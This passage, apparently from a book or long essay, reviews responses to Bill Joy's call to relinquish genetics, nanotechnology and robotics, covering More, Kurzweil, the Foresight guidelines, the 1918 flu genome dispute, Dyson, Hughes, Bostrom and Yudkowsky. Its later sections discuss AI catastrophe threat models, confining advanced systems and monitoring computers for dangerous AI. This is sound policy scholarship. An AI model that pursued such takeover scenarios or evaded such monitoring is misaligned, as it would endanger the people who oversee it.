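Max More attacked relinquishment as unworkable and "ethically appalling". In his essay for the Extropy Institute, he argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them medicine, wealth and military power. He thought even Kurzweil's narrow version would reduce the danger only among those willing to take part, since less cautious developers would refuse it. He therefore wanted open societies to speed up, so that they would have the most advanced knowledge when an attack or accident came from outside.

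More applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence. He called trying to prevent its development futile and proposed working on measures against rogue AIs instead. He left genetic engineering out of his discussion because he thought AI and nanotechnology were much more dangerous. Kurzweil thought the danger from biotechnology would come first. He expected that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to create a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb.

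More began his ethical criticism by comparing Joy's case to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little and might win an infinite reward. Similarly, giving up a few technologies seems a small sacrifice compared with human extinction. But More thought worldwide relinquishment had practically no chance of succeeding and would do enormous harm, because billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the new technologies could cure. Ageing and death, he wrote, were already a "serial extinction" of humanity. That comparison is incomplete, because when people die one by one, others outlive them and have children, and extinction would end that too.

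More also wrote that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he thought survival alone was not enough and valued the free search for knowledge. Few governments would accept those priorities, but the rest of his case does not depend on them.

More's charges that a ban would be futile and cruel are harder to combine than he suggested. A ban that nobody obeyed would not deprive anyone of medicine, so a ban can be both futile and cruel only if it stops hospitals and drug companies but not weapon makers. That could happen, because hospitals and drug companies work in the open and mostly obey the law. But the charge of cruelty then depends on the same assumption as the argument about defences, that a ban mainly restrains responsible people.

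### How much Kurzweil conceded

Kurzweil was the best known of Joy's opponents and also the one who agreed with him most. He shared Joy's fears and said that they disagreed, if at all, about "the granularity of relinquishment that is both feasible and desirable". By granularity he meant how large a piece of technology people should give up at once. Kaczynski took the most extreme position, which was to give up all of it.

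Kurzweil took Joy's side in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange in *Technology Review* with Michael Dertouzos, the director of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, though both men rejected relinquishment. Dertouzos rejected it because he thought people had been incapable of judging where technologies are headed and should not abandon one on the strength of reasoning alone. Kurzweil thought this irrelevant. He replied that nobody needs to foresee every use of biotechnology to see a danger in every college laboratory being able to create self-replicating pathogens. Dertouzos's doubt would also count against narrow bans, because somebody has to predict which designs are dangerous.

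Kurzweil accepted some of the drawbacks that critics attributed to Joy's plan. More had warned that relinquishment would in practice lead to authoritarian control, and Kurzweil later wrote that stopping genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require a totalitarian system. Yet his own programme included regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, as well as professional ethics and technical defences. He wrote that intelligence agencies already used automated word spotting to monitor a large volume of telephone calls, and admitted that balancing such protection with privacy would be a profound challenge.

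In his letter to *Wired*, which the mailing-list post *Responses to Joy in Wired* reproduces, Kurzweil wrote that narrow limits, which he called fine-grained relinquishment, would not solve the problem by themselves but would allow more time to develop defences. Someone could make the same argument for delay in favour of a broad ban that works imperfectly. Kurzweil could resist that conclusion only because he believed that a broad ban would also stop the people developing defences.

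### The Foresight guidelines and the broadcast architecture

Kurzweil's main example of fine-grained relinquishment was the Foresight Institute's safety rules for nanotechnology. The institute held a workshop to draft them in Monterey, California, in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay. Drexler, Merkle and Reynolds were among the participants. According to Jacobstein, who led much of the later work, they were still debating whether the rules were ready for wide publication when the essay came out. They invited Joy to a session in May 2000, where he suggested, among other things, requiring developers to carry insurance. Jacobstein added the feedback to the draft, and *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version on 14 June. The insurance scheme that Joy promoted in 2006 therefore dates back to the weeks after his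 essay, when he was helping his critics improve their alternative to his plan.

The central rule is that an artificial replicator must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Merkle's "broadcast architecture" is one way to meet it. A bacterium carries a complete set of instructions for making another bacterium, so one that escapes from a laboratory can multiply wherever it finds food. In Merkle's design, a central computer transmits the instructions to devices that can carry them out but don't store them. A device can't make another if the transmission stops or it strays out of range. Kurzweil wanted developers to give up any self-replicating machine that contains its own codes for replication, so that every replicator would have to get them from a secure server.

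The guidelines combine this with other safeguards. Designers can make a device depend on an artificial "vitamin", a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature. They can also give it a termination date. If a device must store its own blueprint, they should encrypt it so that any copying error scrambles the whole plan. This is meant to keep the device from evolving as living things do, where a small error sometimes produces a slightly different organism that survives.

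A broadcast system is vulnerable because anyone who takes over its server can direct the devices that obey it. It also doesn't protect against pathogens, the danger Kurzweil expected first. He wrote that a broadcast architecture is impossible in the biological world, where organisms carry their own genes. He hoped that nanotechnology would eventually replace DNA as the source of a cell's instructions, but that prospect was too distant to help in the next few decades.

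Narrow relinquishment works best when the dangerous design turns out to be unnecessary. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that this was true of self-replicating assemblers. A factory full of specialised nanoscale tools could make the same products more efficiently, and a tool removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. The Foresight Institute tightened its guidelines accordingly: designs for molecular manufacturing should use no self-replicating machines. Developers who followed the new rule would give up very little. This approach is much harder to apply to a dangerous virus, because vaccine researchers may need to study the virus itself.

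The guidelines were voluntary, and few organisations had any reason to sign up to them. The nanotechnology company Zyvex became the first corporate supporter in June 2000, but it employed both Merkle and Freitas, who had helped to write them. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", though he noted that they would be easy to relax later.

The guidelines had a brief influence in Washington. In April 2003, Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, Foresight's president, testified at the House Committee on Science hearing *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), and the briefing for the hearing described Joy's essay. According to Freitas and Merkle, the guidelines were then used to word an amendment to a nanotechnology bill, which the House passed in May. The amendment called for a safety study that would cover self-replicating machines, encryption,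 defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. The final law required only a one-time study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

Rules like these protect mainly against accidents. Jacobstein acknowledged that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most guidelines and built-in controls. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* draws a parallel with genetic engineering, where the safety rules scientists adopted at the Asilomar conference worked well for over 25 years but would not restrain a terrorist.

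Merkle's 0.01 per cent could therefore ignore a narrow ban as easily as a broad one, yet he supported a narrow one. In 2000, Freitas had called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and replicate by themselves, with an exception for software simulations. In their 2004 book, he and Merkle endorsed a moratorium or legal ban on the most dangerous systems, and accepted that a small criminal fraction would break it. Merkle evidently thought that an imperfect ban could still be useful. His position is consistent if a narrow ban keeps law-abiding people from causing accidents and leaves defenders free to prepare for those who break it.

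Even a narrow ban needs enforcement, so Vinge's doubt about enforcers who keep the banned technology can apply to narrow bans as well as broad ones. For example, if governments banned free-roaming replicators but kept Kurzweil's "blue goo", police replicators that would hunt them down, the police would hold the most dangerous version of the technology, and nobody else would have the means to stop them from misusing it.

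### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 two teams of American scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918. The US health department published the full genome in GenBank, a public database. On 9 October, KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005) reported that Kurzweil had called the decision extremely dangerous and asked for the data to be removed immediately. Eight days later he and Joy made the case together in the *New York Times*.

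Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called publishing the genome "extremely foolish". They argued that it was more dangerous than a precise design for an atomic bomb, which no responsible scientist would publish. A bomb might kill a million people in a city, but a highly contagious virus could kill tens of millions. The virus also would not require "rare raw materials like plutonium or enriched uranium", in the original wording excerpted by Boing Boing (2005). Joy had built his essay on this contrast in materials five years earlier.

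They wanted scientists to publish particular insights from the work without the complete genome, and suggested sharing the genome only with researchers who gave suitable security assurances. They conceded that removing it from the internet now would be a bit like gathering horses back into the barn. Kurzweil could agree to these limits without abandoning his position, because the limits did not require anyone to give up influenza research. The proposal combined fine-grained relinquishment with the large defence programme Kurzweil had always wanted. The article is evidence that they agreed about dangerous pathogens, but they wrote nothing about nanotechnology or robots, so it does not show how far they still differed on the rest of GNR.

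*Science*, which published one of the studies, acknowledged the concern about terrorism but still required the researchers to deposit the full sequence. Kurzweil and Joy summarised the case for publication, which was that the findings could help scientists across the world detect and defend against future pandemics, including bird flu. Phillip Sharp, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist at MIT, had defended the decision in an editorial in *Science* before their article appeared. He reported that a federal advisory board on biosecurity had judged that the benefits of publication far outweighed the risk of misuse. He also argued that nobody can predict which observations will lead other scientists to new treatments. This is a serious objection to sharing data only with approved researchers, since someone who would have found a treatment may not be among them.

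Kurzweil had recently used much the same argument. In his statement of February 2004, he wrote that restricting knowledge about computer viruses would have slowed the response to them and helped the attackers. Twenty months later he wanted to restrict knowledge about a biological virus. He could defend both views if there were enough approved scientists to develop defences against the virus, or if a single misuse of the influenza genome would be too harmful to risk. Both justifications depend on facts about influenza that are not part of his general argument for open knowledge.

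## Brown, Duguid and Hughes: institutions and regulation can restrain technology

Joy feared what technology would bring and More welcomed it, but both expected it to arrive unless people gave up the research. Brown and Duguid thought optimists and pessimists shared a mistake, which they called technological determinism. This is the belief that technology determines what happens to society, so anyone who understands the technology can foresee the outcome. Brown and Duguid wanted neither a ban nor a race, and expected governments, courts, markets and protest movements to slow and redirect dangerous technologies, as had happened before.

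The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made a similar complaint about biotechnology in *Gene Regime*. He thought one of the greatest obstacles to regulating technological advance was the belief that nobody can control it. Enthusiasts asserted this belief gleefully, and people who wanted to slow technology did so in despair.

### The household reactor and other failed forecasts

Brown and Duguid's main example is a July 1940 article in *Collier's* by R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology. Langer predicted that uranium-235 would soon heat and light homes, and that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power the family car, though people would prefer the family rocket for most journeys. He also expected class, cities and nations to disappear. A 1945 book predicted that manufacturers would replace the country's 30 million cars with atomic ones within a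 few years. As late as 1974, experts predicted that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100 by then.

Brown and Duguid joked that forecasters who take the first step and treat all the others as details are counting "1, 2, 3, . . . one million". The two men found the same jump in Joy's essay, from simulated nanomachines to runaway ones and from self-copying protein fragments to a robot species.

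Brown and Duguid's explanation of why nuclear power fell short of early hopes fits power stations better than cars. Regulators, protesters, worried neighbours and the coal and gas industries all helped to hold back power stations. But a reactor needs heavy shielding, which made it impractical for cars even without protests. The best forecast in their account is in a footnote quoting Oppenheimer, who knew the technology well and wrote bluntly in 1945 that cars and aeroplanes would not run on nuclear units. There was hardly any anti-nuclear movement then, so he was presumably judging from the physics.

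They had a clearer test in the "electronic cottage", the idea that the internet would free people from offices to work for themselves. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2000 that the number of self-employed people outside farming had fallen between 1994 and 1999, while the internet was spreading. It was the first five-year period since 1960 to show a fall.

Failures like these are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when a technology will arrive. Brown and Duguid were right that nobody had laid out a detailed route from simulations of nanotechnology to working devices. But their examples were one-sided. In their article of April 2000, they listed H. G. Wells among the mistaken prophets, although he had described atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914. They also observed that explosive growth, when it happens, is rarely what people predicted, as with the World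 Wide Web after the release of the Mosaic browser. That observation supports uncertainty without giving any particular reason to be calm.

Their own forecasts about machines have fared badly. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the linguistic competence or common sense of a five-year-old. They also cited a poll at Humanoids 2000, a robotics conference at MIT, where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. AI systems now learn from examples, converse fluently and do skilled professional work such as programming. Robots have not displaced humanity, and whether they will is still an open question, but a rating of zero was far too confident.

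Brown and Duguid's deeper reason for doubt was that people learn to speak and judge by living in society, and robots have no social life. They wrote that artificial life would remain mainly a metaphor until machines could, among themselves, form a choir or survive a committee meeting. They did not foresee that a program could learn much of this ability from the written record of human society without taking part in it. They made much the same mistake as Langer, though without his optimism, by assuming that the limits of the machines of 2000 would last.

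### Engineered crops

Genetically modified crops are their strongest case. In the late 1990s agricultural biotechnology seemed unstoppable to both supporters and opponents. Then European governments put up legal and regulatory barriers, protesters in India attacked companies that sold engineered seed, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. In the United States, the grain company Archer Daniels Midland turned away loads that might contain StarLink, an engineered maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed. Its maker, Aventis CropScience, had earned less than a million dollars from licensing StarLink, and the contamination was costing it hundreds of millions. One disappointed supporter told the *New York Times* that food biotechnology was dead.

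He was wrong about that. Farmers now plant several times the area of engineered crops that they did in 2000, mostly in the Americas, while most of Europe grows almost none. Within a couple of years, public resistance changed where the industry sold its seed and what it could sell, which supports Brown and Duguid's claim that society can redirect a technology. The example is weaker against Joy's argument, because a dangerous technology still exists even if it flourishes on only some continents.

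Resistance does not always improve safety either. The policy scholar James Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, pointed out that sterile seeds were the best available way to stop engineered genes from spreading to other plants. Monsanto wanted them to protect its patents. Environmentalists condemned them, partly because farmers would have had to buy new seed every year. Their protests helped to defeat a design that could not reproduce in the wild, a safeguard that the Foresight Institute's guidelines recommend for nanomachines.

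### What a replicator needs

Brown and Duguid argued that nothing replicates entirely by itself. Their example was a tropical seaweed that escaped from aquarium outlets and spread over the sea floor off France and California, but only because the water suited it and nothing there ate it. They expected artificial replicators to depend much more on their surroundings, and cited Merkle, who had written that such systems "function in carefully controlled artificial environments". Designing a machine that can copy itself in a laboratory is already hard, and to thrive outdoors the machine would also need something like the adaptability that living things evolved over hundreds of millions of years. The first replicators would therefore be weak, and people could control them by controlling what they depend on.

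The seaweed's later history partly supports them. In California the authorities found it early, acted soon afterwards and had eradicated it by 2006, but in the Mediterranean it had already spread too far to control.

Brown and Duguid compared Joy's fear with that of Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that population grows geometrically and food production only arithmetically. By their account, his reasoning implied that by 2000 population would have grown 256-fold and food production ninefold. Population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. Malthus's mistake did harm by providing a justification for the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, and they worried that exaggerated fears of technology might make civil liberties look like a luxury.

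In April 2000 they had also called Malthus's warning a self-unfulfilling prophecy, one that helps prevent the disaster it predicts by stirring people to act, and they said the same of Joy's. But their longer chapter attributes the escape from famine to more productive farming and smaller families in the cities. Neither was a response to Malthus, so his case is poor evidence that societies act on warnings.

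The argument from environments is also much weaker for disease than for machines, because a contagious germ lives in people, an environment that exists everywhere and cannot be shut down. Brown and Duguid replied that a virus which kills too efficiently destroys its own hosts, and that people can organise against it through hygiene, sanitary codes and the tracking of outbreaks. Such measures have saved a great many lives. The point about efficiency is less reassuring, since it concerns how long a virus can last and not how many people die first. Smallpox killed roughly three in ten of the people it infected and still persisted for centuries. Brown and Duguid granted that an accidental or malicious release could be grave, and mainly denied that it would destroy society as a whole, which answers Joy's fear of extinction better than his fear of mass destruction.

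### Dertouzos on judging in advance

Michael Dertouzos drew a more radical conclusion from failed forecasts. In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), he argued that nobody can tell beforehand which technologies to forgo. He and his colleagues had built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a two-million-dollar processor among many users. The US defence research agency started the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying more computers by having its contractors share them. But both projects succeeded because they let people share information. He thought even hindsight was little help, since people still cannot say whether cars have been good for society on balance.

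These examples show that inventors often fail to foresee how people will use an invention. Joy's argument requires only that people can recognise a serious danger, which they can sometimes do without judging the technology as a whole. For example, people can see that cars need brakes without deciding whether cars were a good idea. Physicists recognised that an atomic bomb was possible several years before anyone built one.

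Dertouzos made forecasts too, writing that faster chips would not make machines smarter, just as "if you move your arms faster you won't get brighter", and that no technology on the research horizon would lead to intelligent machines. Greater computing power has since been one of the main sources of progress in AI. He wanted people to stay vigilant and "ready to stop, when danger is imminent", but somebody would have to judge when danger was imminent, and he had just argued that such judgements nearly always fail.

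### Dyson's debate with Joy

Freeman Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001 about whether technology was out of control. The organisers asked Joy to take an extreme precautionary position and Dyson an extreme libertarian one, so both may have sounded more certain than they were. Dyson published his side in The New York Review of Books in February 2003, in a review of Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a thriller about escaped nanorobots.

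Dyson agreed that the dangers were real but said Joy had ignored the biologists' record of dealing with them. In the 1970s, when scientists learned to splice DNA, Maxine Singer and Paul Berg called for a moratorium. Biologists everywhere stopped such experiments for ten months while two international conferences worked out guidelines, which forbade the most dangerous experiments. Dyson, too, considered the safety record of these Asilomar rules a success.

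Dyson's other case was biological weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson persuaded his neighbour Henry Kissinger, who persuaded President Nixon, that the American programme endangered the United States more than any enemy. Nixon ended it in 1969, and an international convention followed in 1972. The Soviet Union then violated the convention on a large scale. Dyson still thought the world far better off with it, because it gave other countries legal grounds to complain and to act. *Wait a Nano-Second…* argues that the ban made matters worse. In its account, both superpowers had given germ warfare a low priority, but the Soviet Union expanded its programme once it could gain a decisive advantage over rivals who kept their word. By Dyson's dates, though, the United States had ended its programme three years before the treaty, so the Soviet Union would have had much of that advantage even without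 the treaty.

These are odd cases to bring against Joy, because in both people gave up dangerous work, and Joy had used the second as his own model. Dyson's real objection was to censorship. He quoted the five-step programme Joy had published in the *Washington Post*. The steps were an oath for scientists, compulsory insurance for companies, an international body to examine the dangers of new technology in public, international control of knowledge and technologies too dangerous to sell commercially, and the relinquishment of anything so dangerous that it should never be available.

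Dyson attacked the last two as censorship of inquiry. Three of Joy's five steps need new institutions or laws, which weakens Brown and Duguid's complaint that his remedy was for principled individuals to refuse dangerous work.

Dyson relied on John Milton, who argued in 1644 that Parliament should not license books before publication and should punish them only "thereafter", once they had done harm. Dyson proposed replacing "book" with "experiment" in Milton's argument. He noted that books were also dangerous in an age of religious war, and that the damage could be irreversible. But punishment afterwards is little use against an epidemic, and the gene-splicing guidelines that Dyson praised had forbidden some experiments in advance. He could answer that biologists had adopted those guidelines voluntarily. Voluntary rules protect science from the state, but they don't settle what to do about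 a biologist who ignores them.

### Hughes's global regulator

Hughes wanted government involvement, preferably above the level of the nation state. He agreed with Joy that GNR might cause a catastrophe, and with More that the world would never accept a ban. He welcomed voluntary codes as a way to gain time but thought them inadequate.

Hughes argued from the history of arms control. He wrote that a complete ban on nuclear or biological technology had never been politically feasible, because governments want the peaceful uses of both. The progress so far, which he considered slight, had come from bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the United Nations created in 1957. The agency oversees the safety of civil nuclear power and investigates states that may be using it as cover for weapons. Hughes wanted similar agreements for GNR, with agencies that could inspect laboratories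 and enforce the rules with measures ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He also wanted reviewers to check some research before publication, and a tax on companies that profit from risky technologies to pay for defences. He suggested that giving up technology might be the more dangerous course in the very long run, since people may need it against natural epidemics or an asteroid.

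Hughes acknowledged the obstacles to inspection. Neither the United States nor Russia would accept inspections "anytime, anywhere" in the nuclear treaties of the early 1990s. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect commercial secrets and its own biodefence research. (Hughes mistakenly wrote that it withdrew from the convention itself.) Biological and nanotechnological laboratories can be very small, and he thought the idea of a "facility" was irrelevant to AI, so monitoring would have to cover the world's computer networks. That was a fair description in 2007, before the most capable AI systems needed enormous data centres.

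Regulation therefore has much the same enforcement problem as a ban. Inspectors who cannot find a hidden laboratory under a ban will not find it under a licensing system either. Regulation does let most researchers work legally, so they have less reason to hide and more reason to report those who do. But a legal laboratory is also a good place to conceal forbidden work, as governments had already shown by using nuclear power programmes to hide weapons work. Hughes admitted that his agencies might sound as quixotic as the abolition he rejected, but saw no other choice.

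### The single small group

The third position is least useful against the threat that worried Joy most, which was individuals and small groups. The pressures that Brown and Duguid describe work on organisations that want something from the public, such as customers or a licence. Large financial losses like those StarLink caused Aventis would not deter a group planning mass murder, because such a group does not depend on sales.

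Brown and Duguid trusted the connections between laboratories, where rivals and collaborators constantly watch one another's work. They conceded in a footnote that people who cut themselves off from such networks, as Kaczynski did, can pose a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". Joy disputed that qualification, and they offered little argument against him beyond the limits that environments place on replicators.

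They also pointed to the "I love you" computer virus of 2000, which spread over the internet from a student's computer in Manila to machines around the world. The same network distributed the remedy and helped investigators trace the source. This is a fair example of a society recovering from what one person did, but the recovery came after the damage. Deaths in an epidemic cannot be reversed the way deleted files can be restored from a backup.

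Institutions may still be able to restrain a small group by controlling what it must get from others. Hughes took up a proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church to regulate the machines that assemble DNA to order. Manufacturers would sell them only to approved laboratories, register each one with an international authority and program it to refuse to make dangerous pathogens. Even a lone attacker, with no colleagues to report him, would need such a machine. These controls can work as long as dangerous projects depend on equipment that somebody else makes and sells, but Joy predicted that this dependence would end.

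## Early AI risk writers: change the order of development, because a ban cannot hold

Writers who worried about artificial intelligence agreed with Joy that some technologies might destroy civilisation, and with his critics that nobody could reliably forbid them. Within two years of Joy's essay, they had concluded that people should instead try to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this policy differential technological development.

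### Bostrom's argument of 2002

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom surveyed the ways humanity might go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. In his policy advice, he wrote that it is "probably impossible" to stop people from developing a workable technology that promises large profits. He then made the narrower claim that, in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, "it would be exceedingly difficult to make a ban 100% watertight", at least for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants.

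Joy had argued that the same two features made GNR so dangerous that the research should stop. Bostrom expected attempts to stop it to fail because of those features.

Bostrom thought imperfect regulation might be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little illegal production does little harm. But with nanomachines that replicate in the wild, "even a single breach could be terminal", which is Merkle's point about the 0.01 per cent. The argument therefore applies only to technologies that people can make in secret and that could ruin the world after one failure.

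Bostrom thought people still had some power over how fast each technology develops, and so over which comes first. He argued that they should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up useful ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack. In biology, he wanted governments to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered an advance neutral if it helped attackers and defenders equally, unless a responsible country made it and gained a lead over its enemies.

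This policy resembles a ban. To slow a technology, somebody has to withhold money, refuse permission or keep results secret, and people who ignore the restrictions will carry on developing it. The main difference is that these restrictions only have to last until a defence is ready, so they may succeed despite evasion that would defeat a permanent ban.

Bostrom was also more willing to use force than his remarks on bans suggest. He imagined that a laboratory had just built a general-purpose assembler, when designs for dangerous replicators were already on the internet and no defence existed. He wanted responsible nations to limit the uses of assemblers temporarily, with thorough monitoring, and, if persuasion and threats failed, to attack any country that refused to join. An assembler needs no rare materials or large plants, but he evidently thought a coalition could control assemblers for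 a while if it was prepared to go to war.

### Superintelligence first

Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any human, among the technologies to speed up, writing that "getting superintelligence early is desirable". He thought its dangers would have to be faced eventually in any case, but once it existed it could advise on policy and greatly speed up work on defences against nanotechnology. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, though he allowed that it would help if it was important to reach superintelligence by copying human minds into computers.

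His preference depended on which danger he thought was greatest. He listed ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off third, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. A reader who thought AI was the greatest danger would have reason to want it developed later.

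He also assumed that waiting would not make superintelligence any safer. If it takes decades to learn how to build it safely, an early arrival is worse, even if it protects people from other dangers. Bostrom gave this point more weight in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he noted that a later arrival would leave more time to work out how to control it. The replicators that an early superintelligence was supposed to guard against have not appeared.

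### Yudkowsky and the strategy that needs everybody

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, extended the argument in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) warned that the greatest danger of AI was that people conclude too early that they understand it. He also sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs only a small group with enough skill and money. A majoritarian strategy needs most people to cooperate, as a law does, and a unanimous strategy needs everyone.

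In this scheme, speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, which one group can carry out by itself. Slowing down a bad one is difficult and majoritarian, meaning that most of those involved must cooperate. He wrote that giving up a technology altogether, or "relinquishing" it, to use Joy's word, "tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy". He thought raising a hundred million dollars was hard but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change, so a group that wanted results should normally look for something it could do alone.

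Yudkowsky thought the first AI to pass some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, might decide what happened to everyone. If so, one careless project could undo the caution of all the others, unless a careful project got there first. The institute aimed to be that careful project, and it called the system it wanted to build "Friendly AI". The worst case would be an AI that was strong enough to destroy humanity but could not stop people from building more AIs. Researchers would then keep building them, which Yudkowsky compared to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up.

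He preferred AI to come before nanotechnology, as Bostrom did, provided that the AI was Friendly. He was much less hopeful about shields than Drexler or Kurzweil, and closer to Joy on this question than to Joy's critics. He pointed out that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, that people used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine, and that no shield can stop a nuclear explosion.

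Bostrom and Yudkowsky shared this policy but gave opposite advice about computers, the most important input to AI, which shows how hard the policy is to apply. Bostrom wanted information technology pursued as vigorously as possible, because it could make people collectively smarter. Yudkowsky thought more computing power was harmful on balance, because it made AI easier to build but no easier to build safely. He joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months.

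Later writers kept the policy in spite of this difficulty. *AI Risk and Opportunity* lists differential technological development alongside forming a Friendly AI team and finding ways to confine an advanced system. Others widened it to "differential intellectual progress", under which research on AI safety should outpace research that makes AI more capable. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, pointed out that people do not know what to speed up. Better communication networks, for example, might give a dangerous AI more machines to attack or make those machines harder to attack. Some writers wanted to develop AGI sooner, while hardware was still primitive enough to keep progress gradual.

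### "A few computers"

In the Singularity Institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) cited Joy as a commentator who wanted global regulation and restriction. They replied that AI's benefits, and the advantage it would give to whoever had it, would make a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce. The institute therefore planned to work mainly on Friendly AI. Their argument rests on the incentive to break a treaty, so it would apply even if AI required a scarce material such as plutonium.

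In 2012, a commenter on the forum LessWrong added that governments can track fissile material to some degree, but AI research requires only "a few computers". The commenter seems to have been Luke Muehlhauser, whom Karnofsky named as the institute's executive director in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

The comment also argues that even if a government could put a monitor on every computer, the monitor would have to recognize dangerous AI, and it is hard to know what that looks like before anyone has built it. Joy's inspectors would have had the same problem in a biotechnology company.

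Sotala and Yampolskiy gave the period's most careful assessment of relinquishment in a survey of proposals for dealing with AGI. They traced the idea to the novelist Samuel Butler, who in the nineteenth century called for war to the death against machines. They also cited Joy's essay, Hughes's criticism of giving up AGI, and Kurzweil's distinction between broad and fine-grained relinquishment, and reported that most writers reject the broad kind.

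The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who wanted AGI research to stop, cited societies that had given up technologies. China gave up long-distance seafaring in the 1400s, Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries more recently abandoned the pesticide DDT and the chemicals that destroy ozone. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. They added that DDT and the ozone-destroying chemicals have reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably does not.

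Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that relinquishment was not viable. They knew of no general, multi-use technology like AGI that people had "successfully relinquished for good", and saw no theoretical reason to expect success in future. "For good" is a demanding standard, since a pause of even a few decades might be enough to make a dangerous technology safer, and Japan returned to firearms only after some two centuries. They thought regulation had many of the same problems to a lesser extent, but supported it because an arms race over AGI seemed one of the worst possible outcomes.

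### From copying code to hiding a project

None of these writers set out the whole argument in one place, but together they reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An AI system is software, and people can copy software at almost no cost.
2. Nobody therefore needs rare materials or a large plant to build one.
3. A group can build one cheaply, on ordinary-looking machines, where inspectors will not find it.
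4. The economic and military rewards are so large that somebody will try.
5. One success may be enough to cause a catastrophe.
6. A ban that stops most developers will therefore fail, and people should try to influence the order and safety of development instead.

The argument is weakest where it moves from copying a system to building one. A film studio may spend 200 million dollars and employ thousands of people to make a film that anyone can then copy in minutes, but the ease of copying does not make it possible to shoot such a film in secret. Similarly, a finished AI system might be impossible to contain even though the project that produced it was large, expensive and easy to find.

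Sotala and Yampolskiy came close to noticing this. They repeated the view that AGI needs much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and is much harder to detect. But they also observed that the most advanced research tends to require large investments, which governments might detect without elaborate surveillance. They did not return to this point when they rejected relinquishment.

Their own figures also gave reason to doubt that a few ordinary computers would be enough. Moravec had estimated that the human brain performs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, and Bostrom had put its capacity at around 10<sup>17</sup>. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer could perform about 10<sup>16</sup> and the 500th fastest about 10<sup>13</sup>. Although the units are not strictly comparable, these figures suggest that the 500th fastest was too slow by either estimate, and that even the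 fastest was too slow by Bostrom's. Efficient software might have needed far less computing power than a brain, but nobody had written any that could do what a brain does.

The early writers had some reason to overlook this. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem awaiting a new insight, and said that this was the predominant view in the field. If they were right, anybody might have the insight, and they expected hardware to be plentiful by then. Yet Yudkowsky's complaint about computing power implies that hardware can partly make up for a lack of insight, an idea that also appears in the LessWrong discussion of 2012. With less powerful machines, people would need cleverer software, so limiting progress in computing should delay AGI. A few writers had already proposed restricting hardware for this reason, although one of them, Anthony Berglas, later decided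 that it would not work.

By 2025 some strategists were assuming that states could find their rivals' largest AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states should deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage any project that made the attempt. They described sabotaging a project under way as relatively easy, though a state would have to find the project first. But they also feared that finished AI systems capable of hacking and virology would spread widely and make it easier for rogue actors, including small groups, to cause a catastrophe.

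The claim that somebody will always be tempted is also less secure than it looks, because it assumes that the winner of a race would benefit from winning. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, wrote that his institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried mainly that no one knew how to build a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences, and less about bad people building AI before good people did. He took this as a reason to do research instead of trying to stop bad actors. But if he was right, a government that won the race would be in as much danger as everyone else, and leaders who understood this would have a reason to agree to a halt.

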